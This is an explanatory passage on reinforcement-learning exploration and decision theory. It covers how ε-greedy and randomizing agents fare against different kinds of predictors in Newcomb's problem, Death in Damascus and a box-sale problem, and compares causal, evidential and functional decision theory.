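# Predictors and opponents that penalize or exploit agents that randomize

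## Background: why agents explore at random and what a predictor can see

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behavior according to the numerical reward it receives after each action. The reward gives information only about the action taken, so most agents sometimes try actions they don't currently estimate to be best, often at random. The standard theory assumes that the environment stays the same whatever rule the agent uses to choose its actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) points out that this assumption fails in some environments. For example, a predictor may withhold a prize from an agent it expects to choose at random, or an opponent may act only in rounds when the agent experiments.

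An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is deterministic if every probability is 0 or 1.

### Action values and the ε-greedy rule

The simplest learning problem, called a bandit, has one situation and a few actions, like a row of slot machines. An action's value is the average reward it would bring over many tries. The agent does not know these values, so it keeps an estimate Q(a) for each action a, usually the average reward from a so far. After the nth reward r from action a, Q(a) changes by (r − Q(a))/n. In problems with several situations, the agent keeps an estimate for each pair of situation and action, and counts later rewards as well.

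A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and it can get stuck on a worse action. Suppose machine A always pays $5, while machine B pays $20 or nothing with equal chance, so $10 on average. The agent tries each machine once. Half the time B pays nothing, so the agent's estimate Q(B) is 0 and it plays only A from then on. It never corrects the estimate because it would have to play B again to do so. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* describes the same problem, in which a good action gets a low value by bad luck, "from which it cannot recover".

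The ε-greedy rule is the usual remedy. The agent takes the action it rates highest with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and the random pick is equally likely to be either machine, the unlucky agent plays B in about one round in twenty, so its estimate of B drifts towards $10 and it switches to B. After the switch, it still plays A in one round in twenty and loses $5 each time on average, which is 25 cents per round over all rounds.

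Definitions differ slightly. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, draw the random action only from those the agent does not favour, so the favourite has a probability of exactly 1 − ε. They also normally let ε shrink towards zero. If ε is 1/t in round t, the agent still explores infinitely often, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but the share of rounds it spends exploring falls towards zero.

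All of this is forced exploration, in which the agent follows a rule fixed in advance and takes actions it does not currently think best in order to learn their results. The rule does not have to be random here, since an agent could play B on every twentieth round and learn just as much about these two machines. The argument for unpredictability applies to agents that can reason about themselves.

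### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses this simple choice to show how an agent that knows its own program can reason its way to taking the $5.

Their agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". If P has a proof, the agent finds it, given enough time, and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true because the $5 bill pays $5. The second half is also true because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, then P is true, and the agent can prove this. By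 Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anyone who can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. An agent that reasons with probabilities has a milder form of this problem. The probability of a result given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it will not take the $10, this becomes zero divided by zero, so the formula doesn't limit what the agent can believe about what would happen if it took the $10.

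A little uncertainty about its own hardware does not solve the agent's problem. In one of their examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and knows that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to coincide with insanity, and avoids it for that reason. Taking each action now and then can help, provided the agent can't tell beforehand that it is about to explore. If it could tell, it might apply the results only to cases where it explores and leave its opinion of the ordinary case unchanged. One way to build this in, which Demski and Garrabrant recommend, is a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

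Much of the work on this problem uses a logical inductor, a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to logical and mathematical claims, including claims about its own output, and improves them over time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines it by analogy with a stock market. Each claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price is the procedure's probability for the claim. The procedure is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy and limited risk can make unbounded profits at those prices. For example, it learns to assign about 10% to the claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7, if nobody has a quick way to compute that digit. A logical inductor makes no decisions, so researchers add a rule that the agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff according to the market.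 *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how this agent can get stuck taking the $5. A trader who holds most of the market's wealth bets that the $10, if taken, would turn out worse. The resulting price keeps the agent from taking the $10, and the bet is void unless the agent takes it, so the trader loses nothing and repeats the bet next round. Once the agent explores by a pseudorandom rule, some of these bets are settled, and the agent eventually takes the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of rounds.

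### Newcomb's problem

In the five-and-ten problem, the only forecaster is the agent itself. Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published, adds an outside forecaster. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974), a column in *Scientific American*, printed a restatement by Nozick. Before you choose, a Being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices predicts yours and fills two boxes. Box 1 contains $1,000. Box 2 contains $1,000,000 if the Being predicted that you would take only box 2, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

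| | It predicted "only box 2" | It predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| You take only box 2 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only box 2, and nothing you do now can change what is in box 2. But people who take only box 2 nearly always leave with $1 million, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. If the Being is right with probability q whichever way you choose, taking only box 2 has the higher average when q exceeds 0.5005. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only box 2 and 37 would take both. Most of the rest rejected the set-up or proposed to cheat.

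Both arguments assume the agent makes a single definite choice, but an ε-greedy agent sometimes chooses at random. Even if it has come to favour box 2 alone, it occasionally takes both boxes. What the Being should predict it will do depends on what the Being can see.

### What the predictor has access to

A predictor is any part of the environment whose behaviour depends on a forecast or model of the agent. It can be an ordinary person. Bell and colleagues point to reports of human drivers bullying timid self-driving cars, as one would expect if the drivers know that the cars rarely take risks. Predictors differ in whether they know the agent's action, the random draw that will select it, the probabilities used in the draw, or the program that contains all of these. Most disagreements about whether randomizing is wise come from this difference.

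An *act-foreseeing predictor* knows which action the agent will take, even when the agent decides by tossing a coin. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* suggests giving the Newcomb predictor this ability, so that tossing a coin neither helps the agent nor brings a special penalty.

A *policy-sampling predictor* knows the agent's action probabilities but not the outcome of the agent's random draw, and it forecasts by making one draw of its own from the same probabilities. An insurer does something similar if it sets a driver's premium after watching dashcam footage from one randomly chosen day. If the driver speeds on one day in twenty, the insurer has a one-in-twenty chance of seeing a speeder, and what it sees is independent of whether the driver speeds tomorrow.

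A *most-likely-act predictor* always forecasts the agent's most probable action. For example, a barista who predicts this way starts making your usual coffee when you walk in, even if you often order tea, as long as coffee is the more likely order.

A *randomization-punishing predictor* withholds the prize whenever the agent gives more than one action a positive probability. It is like someone who lends her car only to people who are certain to return it by six. She refuses anyone who will only probably return it by then, even on evenings when that borrower would have been on time. Nozick's own statement of Newcomb's problem includes this rule about randomizing.

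Suppose an agent takes only box 2 with probability 0.9 and both boxes with probability 0.1. The four predictors treat it quite differently:

| Predictor | What it must know | What this agent finds in box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act-foreseeing | The action, coin included | The million, exactly when it takes only box 2 |
| Policy-sampling | The probabilities (or a way to draw from them) | The million nine times in ten, whichever action it takes |
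| Most-likely-act | Which action is most probable | The million, always |
| Randomization-punishing | Whether any second action has a positive probability | Nothing, ever |

A predictor that has the agent's source code could still be any of these. If the program gets its random numbers from a formula and the predictor also has the formula's starting number, one run of the program reveals the action. If the randomness comes from a physical device that the predictor cannot read, one run shows only one action the agent might take. Bell and colleagues note that extracting the exact probabilities from the code may not be feasible, but a predictor can always estimate them by sampling. Sampling is a poor way to tell whether an agent never takes an action or takes it very rarely, since a thousand runs will miss a one-in-a-thousand action about 37% of the time. So a predictor that can only run the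 agent will have trouble punishing all randomness, however slight. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies environments of roughly this sort, which simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done.

### Why randomizing needs a special reason

Against an environment that takes no notice of how the agent chooses, a coin is never necessary. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, begins with a driver at an empty crossroads who could toss a coin to decide whether to obey the stop sign. Say that driving through is worth v₁ on average, allowing for the small chance of a fine, and stopping is worth v₂. A coin that selects driving through with probability p is then worth

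p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₂,

and a weighted average never exceeds the larger of the two numbers in it. Whichever action is better, the driver does at least as well by simply taking it.

The same argument applies to long interactions. An agent could toss all its coins before it starts. Each possible set of results would turn its random policy into a deterministic plan that specifies an action for every possible history of actions and observations. The value of the random policy is the average value of these plans, so at least one plan is worth as much. This holds even if the environment reacts to everything the agent has done, as long as it does not react to the probabilities themselves. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, which deals with environments that may depend on the whole history, leaves random policies out of its analysis for this reason. Exploration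 does not require randomness either, because an agent that assigns a probability to each environment it might be in can work out which experiments are worth doing and carry them out on a schedule.

The plans do need memory, since the agent must know which history it is in. For example, an agent might have to turn left at one junction and right at the next to get out of a corridor. If the junctions look alike and it cannot remember whether it has already passed one, it must use the same rule at both. Any deterministic rule makes it turn the same way twice and fail, but flipping a fair coin at each junction gets it out one time in four. Icard regards limited memory as a sound reason to randomize, even for an agent that is ideal in every other respect.

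The averaging argument assumes that the agent knows its environment, or at least has a probability for each possible one. An agent that wants the best guarantee against every possible opponent instead maximizes its worst-case expected payoff, and randomizing can raise that payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, each deterministic choice loses to some reply, while choosing uniformly at random breaks even on average against every reply.

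Predictors undermine the argument in another way. If the reward for each action depends on the probability p that the agent takes the first one, the expected reward becomes p·v₁(p) + (1 − p)·v₂(p). Its graph is no longer a straight line between the two certain choices. It may peak in the middle, as it does against a rock-paper-scissors player who learns your probabilities before moving, or it may drop as soon as p moves away from 0 or 1. Bell and colleagues call a decision process Newcomblike if rewards and transitions may depend on the policy in this way. The original argument still holds if the predictor foresees the action itself, because the reward then depends only on the action the agent takes.

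The first question is how much an agent loses when it must explore in front of a predictor or an opponent. The loss may be far more than the 25 cents a round that exploring cost on the slot machines. The agent might hide its coin flips from the predictor, but this may not help, because what an action earns when nobody expected it may be a bad guide to what it earns as a habit. The averaging argument also no longer settles whether the agent should use a deterministic policy or a random one. Thought experiments can show that a loss is possible with a stipulated predictor, but not how often such predictors occur. Proofs cover every learner that meets their conditions, though many hold only in the limit of endless play. Simulation and observation are needed to find out how large the effects are over a finite run, and whether people and programs really do forecast one another in these ways.

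## Thought experiments with a single prediction: when randomizing is punished and when it pays

### Nozick's clause about coin flips

In the first note of his 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem, Nozick specifies that the Being does not put the million in box 2 if it predicts that you will consciously randomize your choice. His examples are flipping a coin, and taking one action if the next object you see is blue and the other if it isn't. In the restatement Gardner printed in 1974, the rule covers anyone who will base the choice "on some random event".

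Nozick gives no reason for the rule in the note. Without it, the problem would not specify what box 2 contains for someone who is about to toss a coin, because neither of the Being's other predictions, "only box 2" and "both boxes", describes that person. The rule makes tossing a coin plainly a bad idea, so the reader has to choose between the two arguments that Nozick wanted to compare.

Readers of *Scientific American* looked for other ways to outwit the Being. One proposed a device that scans the boxes, so that he would never open an empty one. Others hoped to settle on box 2 while the Being was still watching and then change their minds at the last minute. Nozick replied to both that the Being could foresee this too. That reply works less well against a coin, because the Being might know everything about you and still not know how the coin will land. The rule deals with this by making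 the million depend on whether you will use a coin at all.

Nozick's rule applies only to people who "consciously" randomize. A person whose hand slips towards both boxes one time in a hundred has not consciously randomized, so Nozick's Being might still fill box 2 for her, but the randomization-punishing predictor would leave it empty.

### What a 1% chance of taking both boxes costs

Suppose an agent takes only box 2 with probability 0.99 and both boxes with probability 0.01. An agent that always took only box 2 would get $1,000,000 from any of the four predictors.

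| Predictor | Expected payoff with a 1% chance of taking both | Change from $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Act-foreseeing | $990,010 | −$9,990 |
| Policy-sampling | $990,010 | −$9,990 |
| Most-likely-act | $1,000,010 | +$10 |
| Randomization-punishing | $10 | −$999,990 |

Against a predictor that foresees the agent's actual choice, the agent gets the million 99 times in 100 and $1,000 the other time, so its expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. Leslie (1991) imagines such a predictor. The chooser has faced the boxes 20,000 times, often deciding at the last moment and as randomly as he can, and each time he has found a message from a "Professor Laplace", who had predicted his choice.

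The policy-sampling predictor gives the same average by a different route. Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, works it out for an agent that takes only box 2 with probability p, facing a predictor that fills the box with the same probability p. The predictor and the agent make separate draws, so there are four combinations. One of them pays nothing, and the other three contribute

1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

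This is largest at p = 1, so the agent should always take only box 2. At p = 0.99 it loses $9,990 on average, because the 1% chance that the predictor draws "both boxes" costs it $10,000 and occasionally taking both boxes earns back only $10. Unlike Professor Laplace, a policy-sampling predictor then leaves box 2 empty 1% of the time whatever the agent goes on to do, so taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking one would have. This matters a good deal to an agent that learns from its rewards.

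Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, argue that the two classic solutions to Newcomb's problem assume different games. In the first game, the probability of each prediction given each choice is fixed in advance, and if the predictor is accurate enough, the best strategy is to take only box 2 with certainty. In the second, the prediction is independent of the choice, and it is best to take both boxes whatever the probability that box 2 is full. Aaronson's predictor draws its prediction independently of the agent's draw, as in the second game, but the odds of its draw change whenever the agent changes its own odds, as in the first.

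The most-likely-act predictor always forecasts "only box 2" for this agent, so box 2 always contains the million, and the agent gets another $1,000 the one time in a hundred that it takes both boxes. The randomization-punishing predictor never fills box 2, so the agent gets $1,000 when it takes both boxes and nothing otherwise.

The last case is unusual because exploring less does not reduce the loss unless ε is exactly zero. An agent that takes both boxes one time in a million still finds box 2 empty, and its expected payoff is a tenth of a cent. If it could not stop randomizing, it would do better to take both boxes nearly every time, for an expected payoff of almost $1,000.

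A predictor can come close to this by sampling. Suppose it makes 100 draws from the agent's probabilities and fills box 2 only if every draw is "only box 2". The agent with a 1% chance of taking both boxes passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and expects about $366,000. With 1,000 draws it expects about $53. But an agent that takes both boxes one time in a million nearly always passes even with 1,000 draws, and loses only about $1,000 on average.

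### Beating the predictor with a quantum coin

The online essay *Cheating Omega* bases a scheme on the $10 gain against a most-likely-act predictor. Omega is a common name for Newcomb's Being in online discussions. The chooser flips a quantum coin twice and takes both boxes only if it lands tails both times. An ordinary random-number program would not work, because a good enough predictor could rerun it. The chooser has a 75% chance of taking only box 2, so Omega predicts that choice and fills the box. The chooser's expected payoff is $1,000,250. Moving the odds closer to even can bring the gain arbitrarily close to $500, as long as taking only box 2 remains more likely.

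The essay then lets Omega make mistakes. If Omega reverses 1% of its forecasts at random, the chooser expects $990,250 with the coins and $990,000 without them. If it reverses 49.9% of them, the figures are $501,250 and $501,000. The gain is always $250 because the coins let the chooser collect an extra $1,000 a quarter of the time, and Omega's mistakes don't depend on how the coins land.

All of this assumes that Omega forecasts the likelier act. That is sensible if Omega wants to be right as often as possible, since it will be right about this chooser 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% if it drew its forecast at random using the chooser's own odds. But Newcomb's problem doesn't specify Omega's goal, and if Omega did draw its forecast that way, the chooser would average only $750,250. Compared with always one-boxing, randomizing gains the chooser $250 if Omega forecasts the likelier act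 and loses $249,750 if Omega samples. The chooser therefore needs to be more than 99.9% sure that Omega forecasts the likelier act before randomizing is worthwhile. Other odds give the same threshold, because the gain and the loss change in proportion.

Using a quantum coin doesn't change this. In the discussion under his post, Aaronson notes that the predictor needs to know only the probabilities of your choices, not which one you will make. He grants that one might still doubt whether a predictor could learn your brain's state, since quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state.

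Readers of *Cheating Omega* proposed several ways for Omega to counter randomizing. One pointed to Nozick's clause. Another suggested that Omega should leave box 2 empty unless you take only that box with probability 1. A third objected that nobody would get the million then, since you might die before choosing. The second reader then lowered the requirement to 99.95%, at which randomizing can gain you no more than 50 cents.

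Another proposal has Omega remove a share of the million equal to your probability of taking both boxes. The essay's author replied that this would be a different game, because Omega may only fill the box or leave it empty. That is true of this proposal, but a policy-sampling predictor follows the rule and produces the same average payoff.

The essay ends with a joke that in effect lets Omega foresee the coin. Omega reveals that it predicts by tossing its own quantum coin and destroys the universe whenever it is wrong, so anyone still alive to open the boxes finds that it was right. Among survivors, the two-coin scheme pays an average of $750,250. The horrified chooser takes only box 2.

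### When an unpredictable coin pays

Predictable people are rewarded in Newcomb's problem but die in Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory. Death is coming for you tomorrow, and you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. He has already chosen which city to visit by predicting where you will be, and you live if you are in the other one.

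Bell and colleagues give survival a value of 10 and death a value of 0, and let Death choose his city by one draw from your own probabilities. Say you stay in Damascus with probability p. You survive if you stay and he goes to Aleppo, or if you flee and he goes to Damascus. Each of these has probability p(1 − p), so the value of your policy is

10 × 2p(1 − p) = 20p(1 − p).

The expected payoff, 20p(1 − p), is 0 if you are certain to stay or certain to flee. It peaks at 5 when p = 1/2, so the only optimal policy is to flip a fair coin. Even a little forced exploration helps. An ε-greedy agent that favours Damascus and goes to Aleppo one time in ten gets an average of 20 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8, while a greedy agent gets nothing.

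The result depends on Death not knowing how the coin will land. If he does know, he is always in the city you choose, and every policy is worth 0. If he instead goes to the city where you are more likely to be, you survive only when you go to the other one, and the same ε-greedy agent gets 1.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a similar problem with money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing $3. He pays $1 for something worth 75 cents on average, and would do better to buy nothing.

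Buying becomes profitable on average if the buyer chooses a box by flipping a fair coin that the seller can't predict. If she thought he would buy one of the boxes, she filled the other, and the coin sends him to the full one half the time. He then gets $1.50 on average for his dollar, a gain of 50 cents. If she thought he would buy neither, both boxes are full and he gains $2.

The seller can guard against this by penalizing randomization, as Nozick's Being does. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomize. They point out that even if she cannot predict how his coin will land, she should be able to predict his decision to flip it as easily as any other decision. If she predicts it correctly, he pays a dollar for an empty box.

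The seller can profit from a buyer who can't randomize even if her predictions are right only 51% of the time, rather than 75%. She puts slightly more than $2, but less than about $2.04, in the box she expects him to leave. The box he takes is then worth less than a dollar on average, whereas each box would be worth more than a dollar if he were truly unpredictable. Any predictability at all can therefore cost him money.

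### When is it best to randomize?

A coin costs money in Newcomb's problem and saves lives in Damascus, although the predictor can be of the same type in both. To see why, take any problem with two actions and a policy-sampling predictor. Let p be the probability that the agent takes action 1. Write u₁₂ for the payoff if the agent takes action 1 when the predictor forecast action 2, and so on for the other three combinations. The agent and the predictor each draw once from the same probabilities, so the value of the policy is

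V(p) = p²u₁₁ + p(1 − p)(u₁₂ + u₂₁) + (1 − p)²u₂₂.

This is a quadratic in p, and the coefficient of p² is

C = u₁₁ + u₂₂ − u₁₂ − u₂₁.

If C is positive, the graph curves upwards like a valley, and if C is zero, it is a straight line. In both cases, no point between the ends is higher than both of them, so the agent can do strictly better by randomizing only if C is negative.

| Problem | Payoffs when the forecast is right (u₁₁, u₂₂) | Payoffs when it is wrong (u₁₂, u₂₁) | C |
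|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, action 1 = only box 2 | 1,000,000 and 1,000 | 0 and 1,001,000 | 0 |
| Death in Damascus | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 | −20 |
| The box sale, choosing between the boxes | −1 and −1 | 2 and 2 | −6 |
| Coordination game | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 3 |

Newcomb's problem falls exactly on the boundary because taking both boxes adds the same $1,000 whatever the forecast, so Aaronson's formula has no p² term. In the box sale, V(p) is −1 + 6p(1 − p) for a buyer who always buys one of the two boxes. A fair coin again gives the 50-cent gain, while a buyer who always picks the same box loses his dollar because this seller always predicts his choice correctly.

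A negative C does not guarantee that randomizing is best, because the payoff curve may peak outside the range from 0 to 1. Checking the slope at both ends of that range shows that randomizing is strictly best exactly when the average payoff from the two wrong forecasts is higher than the payoff from each right forecast, that is, when (u₁₂ + u₂₁)/2 is greater than both u₁₁ and u₂₂. Suppose Newcomb's Being adds a $5,000 bonus for anyone who takes both boxes after it predicted "only box 2". C is now −5,000, but the wrong forecasts pay $0 and $1,006,000, which average $503,000. This is well below the $1,000,000 for taking only box 2 as predicted, so the agent should still do that with certainty.

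The coordination game, which Bell and colleagues also use, shows how badly randomizing can do. The agent gets 2 if it and the predictor both draw action 1, 1 if they both draw action 2, and nothing otherwise. Always taking action 1 earns 2. The worst policy takes action 1 with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3. Under that policy, both actions have the same expected payoff, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows this policy. The worst policy in the game is therefore ratifiable, as are the two deterministic ones.

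The same formula gives the cost of a little forced exploration. An agent that normally takes action 1 but takes action 2 with a small probability ε loses about

ε(u₁₁ − u₂₁) + ε(u₁₁ − u₁₂).

The first term is the ordinary loss from taking the wrong action, which the agent would also incur on a slot machine. The second is the loss from making the predictor expect the wrong action. In the coordination game the two are equal, so the agent loses about twice as much by exploring in front of the predictor as it does with a partner who always plays action 1. With ε = 0.1, the exact losses are 0.37 with the predictor and 0.2 with the partner. In Death in Damascus both terms are negative, so the agent gains by exploring.

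### Would a causal decision theorist pay for a coin?

This calculation assumes that the agent should choose p with its effect on the forecast in mind. Many philosophers reject this assumption. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would cause. It treats a forecast already made as fixed, so it recommends taking both of Newcomb's boxes. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how well things are likely to go given that you do it. The act therefore counts as evidence of what the predictor foresaw, and the theory recommends taking only box 2.

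In the box sale, a causal buyer reasons that at least one box must contain money, since the seller cannot have expected him to buy both. The probabilities he assigns to the two boxes being full therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. He expects to gain at least 50 cents from that box and buys it, but on average he loses 25 cents. His estimate would have been correct if he had been unpredictable.

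Tossing a coin would keep the buyer from losing money, but causal decision theory never requires him to toss one. With the forecast fixed, the coin is worth the average of the two boxes, so at best he is indifferent between tossing it and buying the better box. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he could then break the tie by alphabetical order without violating the theory, and go on losing money. Adding a cent to one of the boxes might remove the tie altogether.

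The buyer's choice depends on how the seller punishes randomizing. If she only predicts it and leaves the boxes empty in advance, a causal buyer may suspect that both are empty and buy nothing, which saves him money. If she instead watches him and removes the money when she sees him toss a coin, tossing it causes the loss, so he picks a box without the coin and loses his 25 cents as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer also let her offer, a day earlier, to cancel the sale for 20 cents. He accepts because he foresees that he will buy a box and that it will probably be empty. If he had been sure of using a secret coin the next day, he would have expected a profit and refused.

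Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends evidential decision theory, put the point more sharply in 2014 by charging for the coin. In his "Dicing with Death", a merchant in Damascus offers you a coin toss for a small fee. Death can predict whether you will accept, but not how the coin will land. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, goes through Ahmed's calculation. Let a be your probability that Death is in Aleppo, and let d be the fee. For a causal decision theorist, the three options are worth:

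| Option | Value with Death's location fixed |
|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 10a |
| Go to Aleppo | 10(1 − a) |
| Buy the coin toss | 5 − d |

The first two values add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5, and buying the coin toss is never the best option, however cheap it is. But people who go straight to either city nearly always die, while those who buy the toss survive half the time. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false.

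The most useful reply is that a causal decision theorist may not need the merchant's coin, because her own deliberation in effect gives her a free one. Schwarz (2017), in a paper also called *Dicing with death*, follows what happens as she thinks. As she leans towards Damascus, she becomes more confident that Death is there, and Aleppo starts to look better. The reverse happens as she leans towards Aleppo. She ends up exactly undecided, and something other than reasoning has to break the tie. Schwarz quotes Harper's remark that such a person "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device".

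Whether her coin works depends on what Death can foresee. Schwarz compares the average results if the causal agent stays undecided and the evidential agent buys the toss whenever it helps:

| What Death can foresee | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the merchant's coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the merchant's coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
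| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument depends on the case in the third row. In the first two, the evidential agent either pays for something she could have had free or dies because she has decided where to go. Judging by the table, the dispute seems to be more about which sources of randomness Death can predict than about causation.

Schwarz thinks the third row is not quite right either. If Death knows how your indecision will end, being undecided means certain death, and any of the three options looks better. But none of them is stable. For example, once you expect to buy the coin toss, you think Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo gives you the same chance of survival without the fee. He concludes that causal decision theory may have no recommendation here. It could add a rule for ranking unstable choices, and the coin ranks best on the measure he suggests.

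He also asks whether buying the toss is as obviously right as it seems. Suppose the toss would cost an agent her arms. If she is sure she will pay, she has an even chance of surviving if she keeps her arms and walks to Aleppo instead, so paying looks odd from her point of view. But this does not help her much, because if she is the kind of person who would then go to Aleppo without paying, Death can foresee that and will be there.

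Lu objects to the set-up instead. Lu argues that we need some explanation of why Death can predict every human choice but not one merchant's coin, and that once we supply one, the intuition in favour of the coin becomes much weaker. Causal decision theorists can then accept the strange verdict. This objection has some force against a supernatural Death, but much less against a predictor that reads a program, because such a predictor may know that the program will consult a physical random-number device and still have no access to the device.

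Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, defends causal decision theory in some related problems by appealing to risk aversion, but concedes that this can't be the whole answer, given Ahmed's example. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argue that the example shows that causal decision theory leaves out some of what depends on your choice. They propose functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. If Death makes its forecast by working out the same function, the forecast changes with the output. An agent using functional decision theory can see that if it bought the coin toss, Death could only guess.

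Another suggestion is to look for a ratifiable choice, one that still looks best once you know you are going to make it. If the agent can't flip a coin, neither Death in Damascus nor the box sale has one. The online article *Death in Damascus* shows that a causal agent that chooses anyway can lose money. It offers the agent a $1 ticket that pays $11 if the agent survives. The agent thinks it has at least an even chance of surviving in the better-looking city, so it buys the ticket. After choosing the city, it realizes that Death will be there too and sells the ticket back for a cent.

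An unpredictable coin restores a ratifiable choice in the box sale, which is to buy each box with probability 1/2. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that no choice is ratifiable if the seller punishes randomizing. If you know that you will randomize, you expect both boxes to be empty and would rather buy neither. If you know that you will buy neither, you expect both to be full and would rather buy one. They also mention a cautious version of causal decision theory that considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. An agent who follows this version buys no box, and so loses nothing, and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

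### Is it fair to punish randomizing?

An agent that loses money to a predictor that punishes randomizing might complain that the game is rigged. Arbital makes this complaint about Nozick's clause. The site presents logical decision theory, a family of views championed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that includes functional decision theory. It says the clause "violates algorithm-independence", meaning that the payoff depends on how the agent decides and not only on what it decides, so it replaces Nozick's Being with one that can foresee coin flips.

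The requirement has a good motive. As Oesterheld and Conitzer note, for any decision theory, one can invent a predictor that pays people for following some other theory. Losing to such a predictor is not evidence about whether the theory is good. This matters especially to Yudkowsky and Soares, who recommend their theory partly because agents who follow it end up richer. That argument would be worthless if the predictors rewarded those agents just for following the theory.

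Causal decision theorists make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem itself. In Lu's summary, Gibbard and Harper hold that if a good predictor chooses to reward predicted irrationality, irrational people will be rich, but this is no reason to become irrational. James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, adds that people who take both boxes were never offered the same options as people who take one. In his view, those who took both chose between $1,000 and nothing, and they chose correctly. Defenders of taking only box 2 can answer that the Being cares only about the choice, so anyone can have the million by taking one box, whatever their reason or method.

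That answer doesn't work for Nozick's clause as he wrote it. Suppose two people each have an even chance of taking both boxes, one because she will toss a coin and the other because he is undecided and noise in his brain will settle the choice. Their probabilities are the same, but only she consciously randomizes, so the Being treats them differently based on how they decide.

In one version of their example, Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller follows a better rule. She leaves the boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer's choice would depend on how the coin lands, so she doesn't penalize a buyer who tosses a coin and ignores it. The randomization-punishing predictor also ignores the method and looks only at the probabilities. Whether this counts as responding to behavior depends on what behavior includes. If it means the action, the predictor is unfair, because someone who was certain to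 take only box 2 and someone who was 99% likely to do so may take the same action, yet the first finds a million and the second finds nothing.

But this standard rules out too much. A policy-sampling predictor sometimes leaves box 2 empty for a person who takes only box 2, so it would be unfair too. Only predictors that foresee the action would be fair, and an agent never needs to randomize against those. Anyone who uses Death in Damascus to argue for randomizing must allow Death to respond to the agent's probabilities, so they can't call a predictor unfair just because it responds to those probabilities more harshly.

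The predictor that punishes randomization can still be criticized as unrealistic. Bell and colleagues mostly study processes in which a small change in the policy makes only a small change in the rewards. They think many real cases are like this, since rewards change gradually when a predictor estimates the agent's probabilities by sampling. The randomization-punishing predictor is different because its prize disappears if the agent gives a second action any probability at all. Oesterheld and Conitzer, however, see no reason to think that detecting randomization is less realistic than predicting a deterministic choice. Both views can be right, because it may be easy to notice that a program calls a random-number generator when it chooses, but very hard to discover by running the program that it has a one-in-a-million chance of taking a second action.

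Oesterheld and Conitzer offer another test, which doesn't use the word "fair". They ask whether the agent loses money voluntarily, when it could have kept what it had. A buyer who keeps randomizing against a seller who punishes it fails this test, since he could always decline to buy. The test is harder to apply to an ε-greedy agent, because the agent never decides to randomize. Its designer fixed ε beforehand, and the agent cannot stop randomizing even after it has worked out that this keeps box 2 empty. The designer could have set ε to zero, but then the agent would have needed another way to learn the value of taking only box 2.

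## Thought experiments with learning agents: exploration that the predictor cannot foresee

A designer who wants the agent to keep exploring could try to hide from the predictor which rounds it will explore in. The agent could then try each action without changing the prediction, but it would learn only what each action earns when the predictor didn't expect it.

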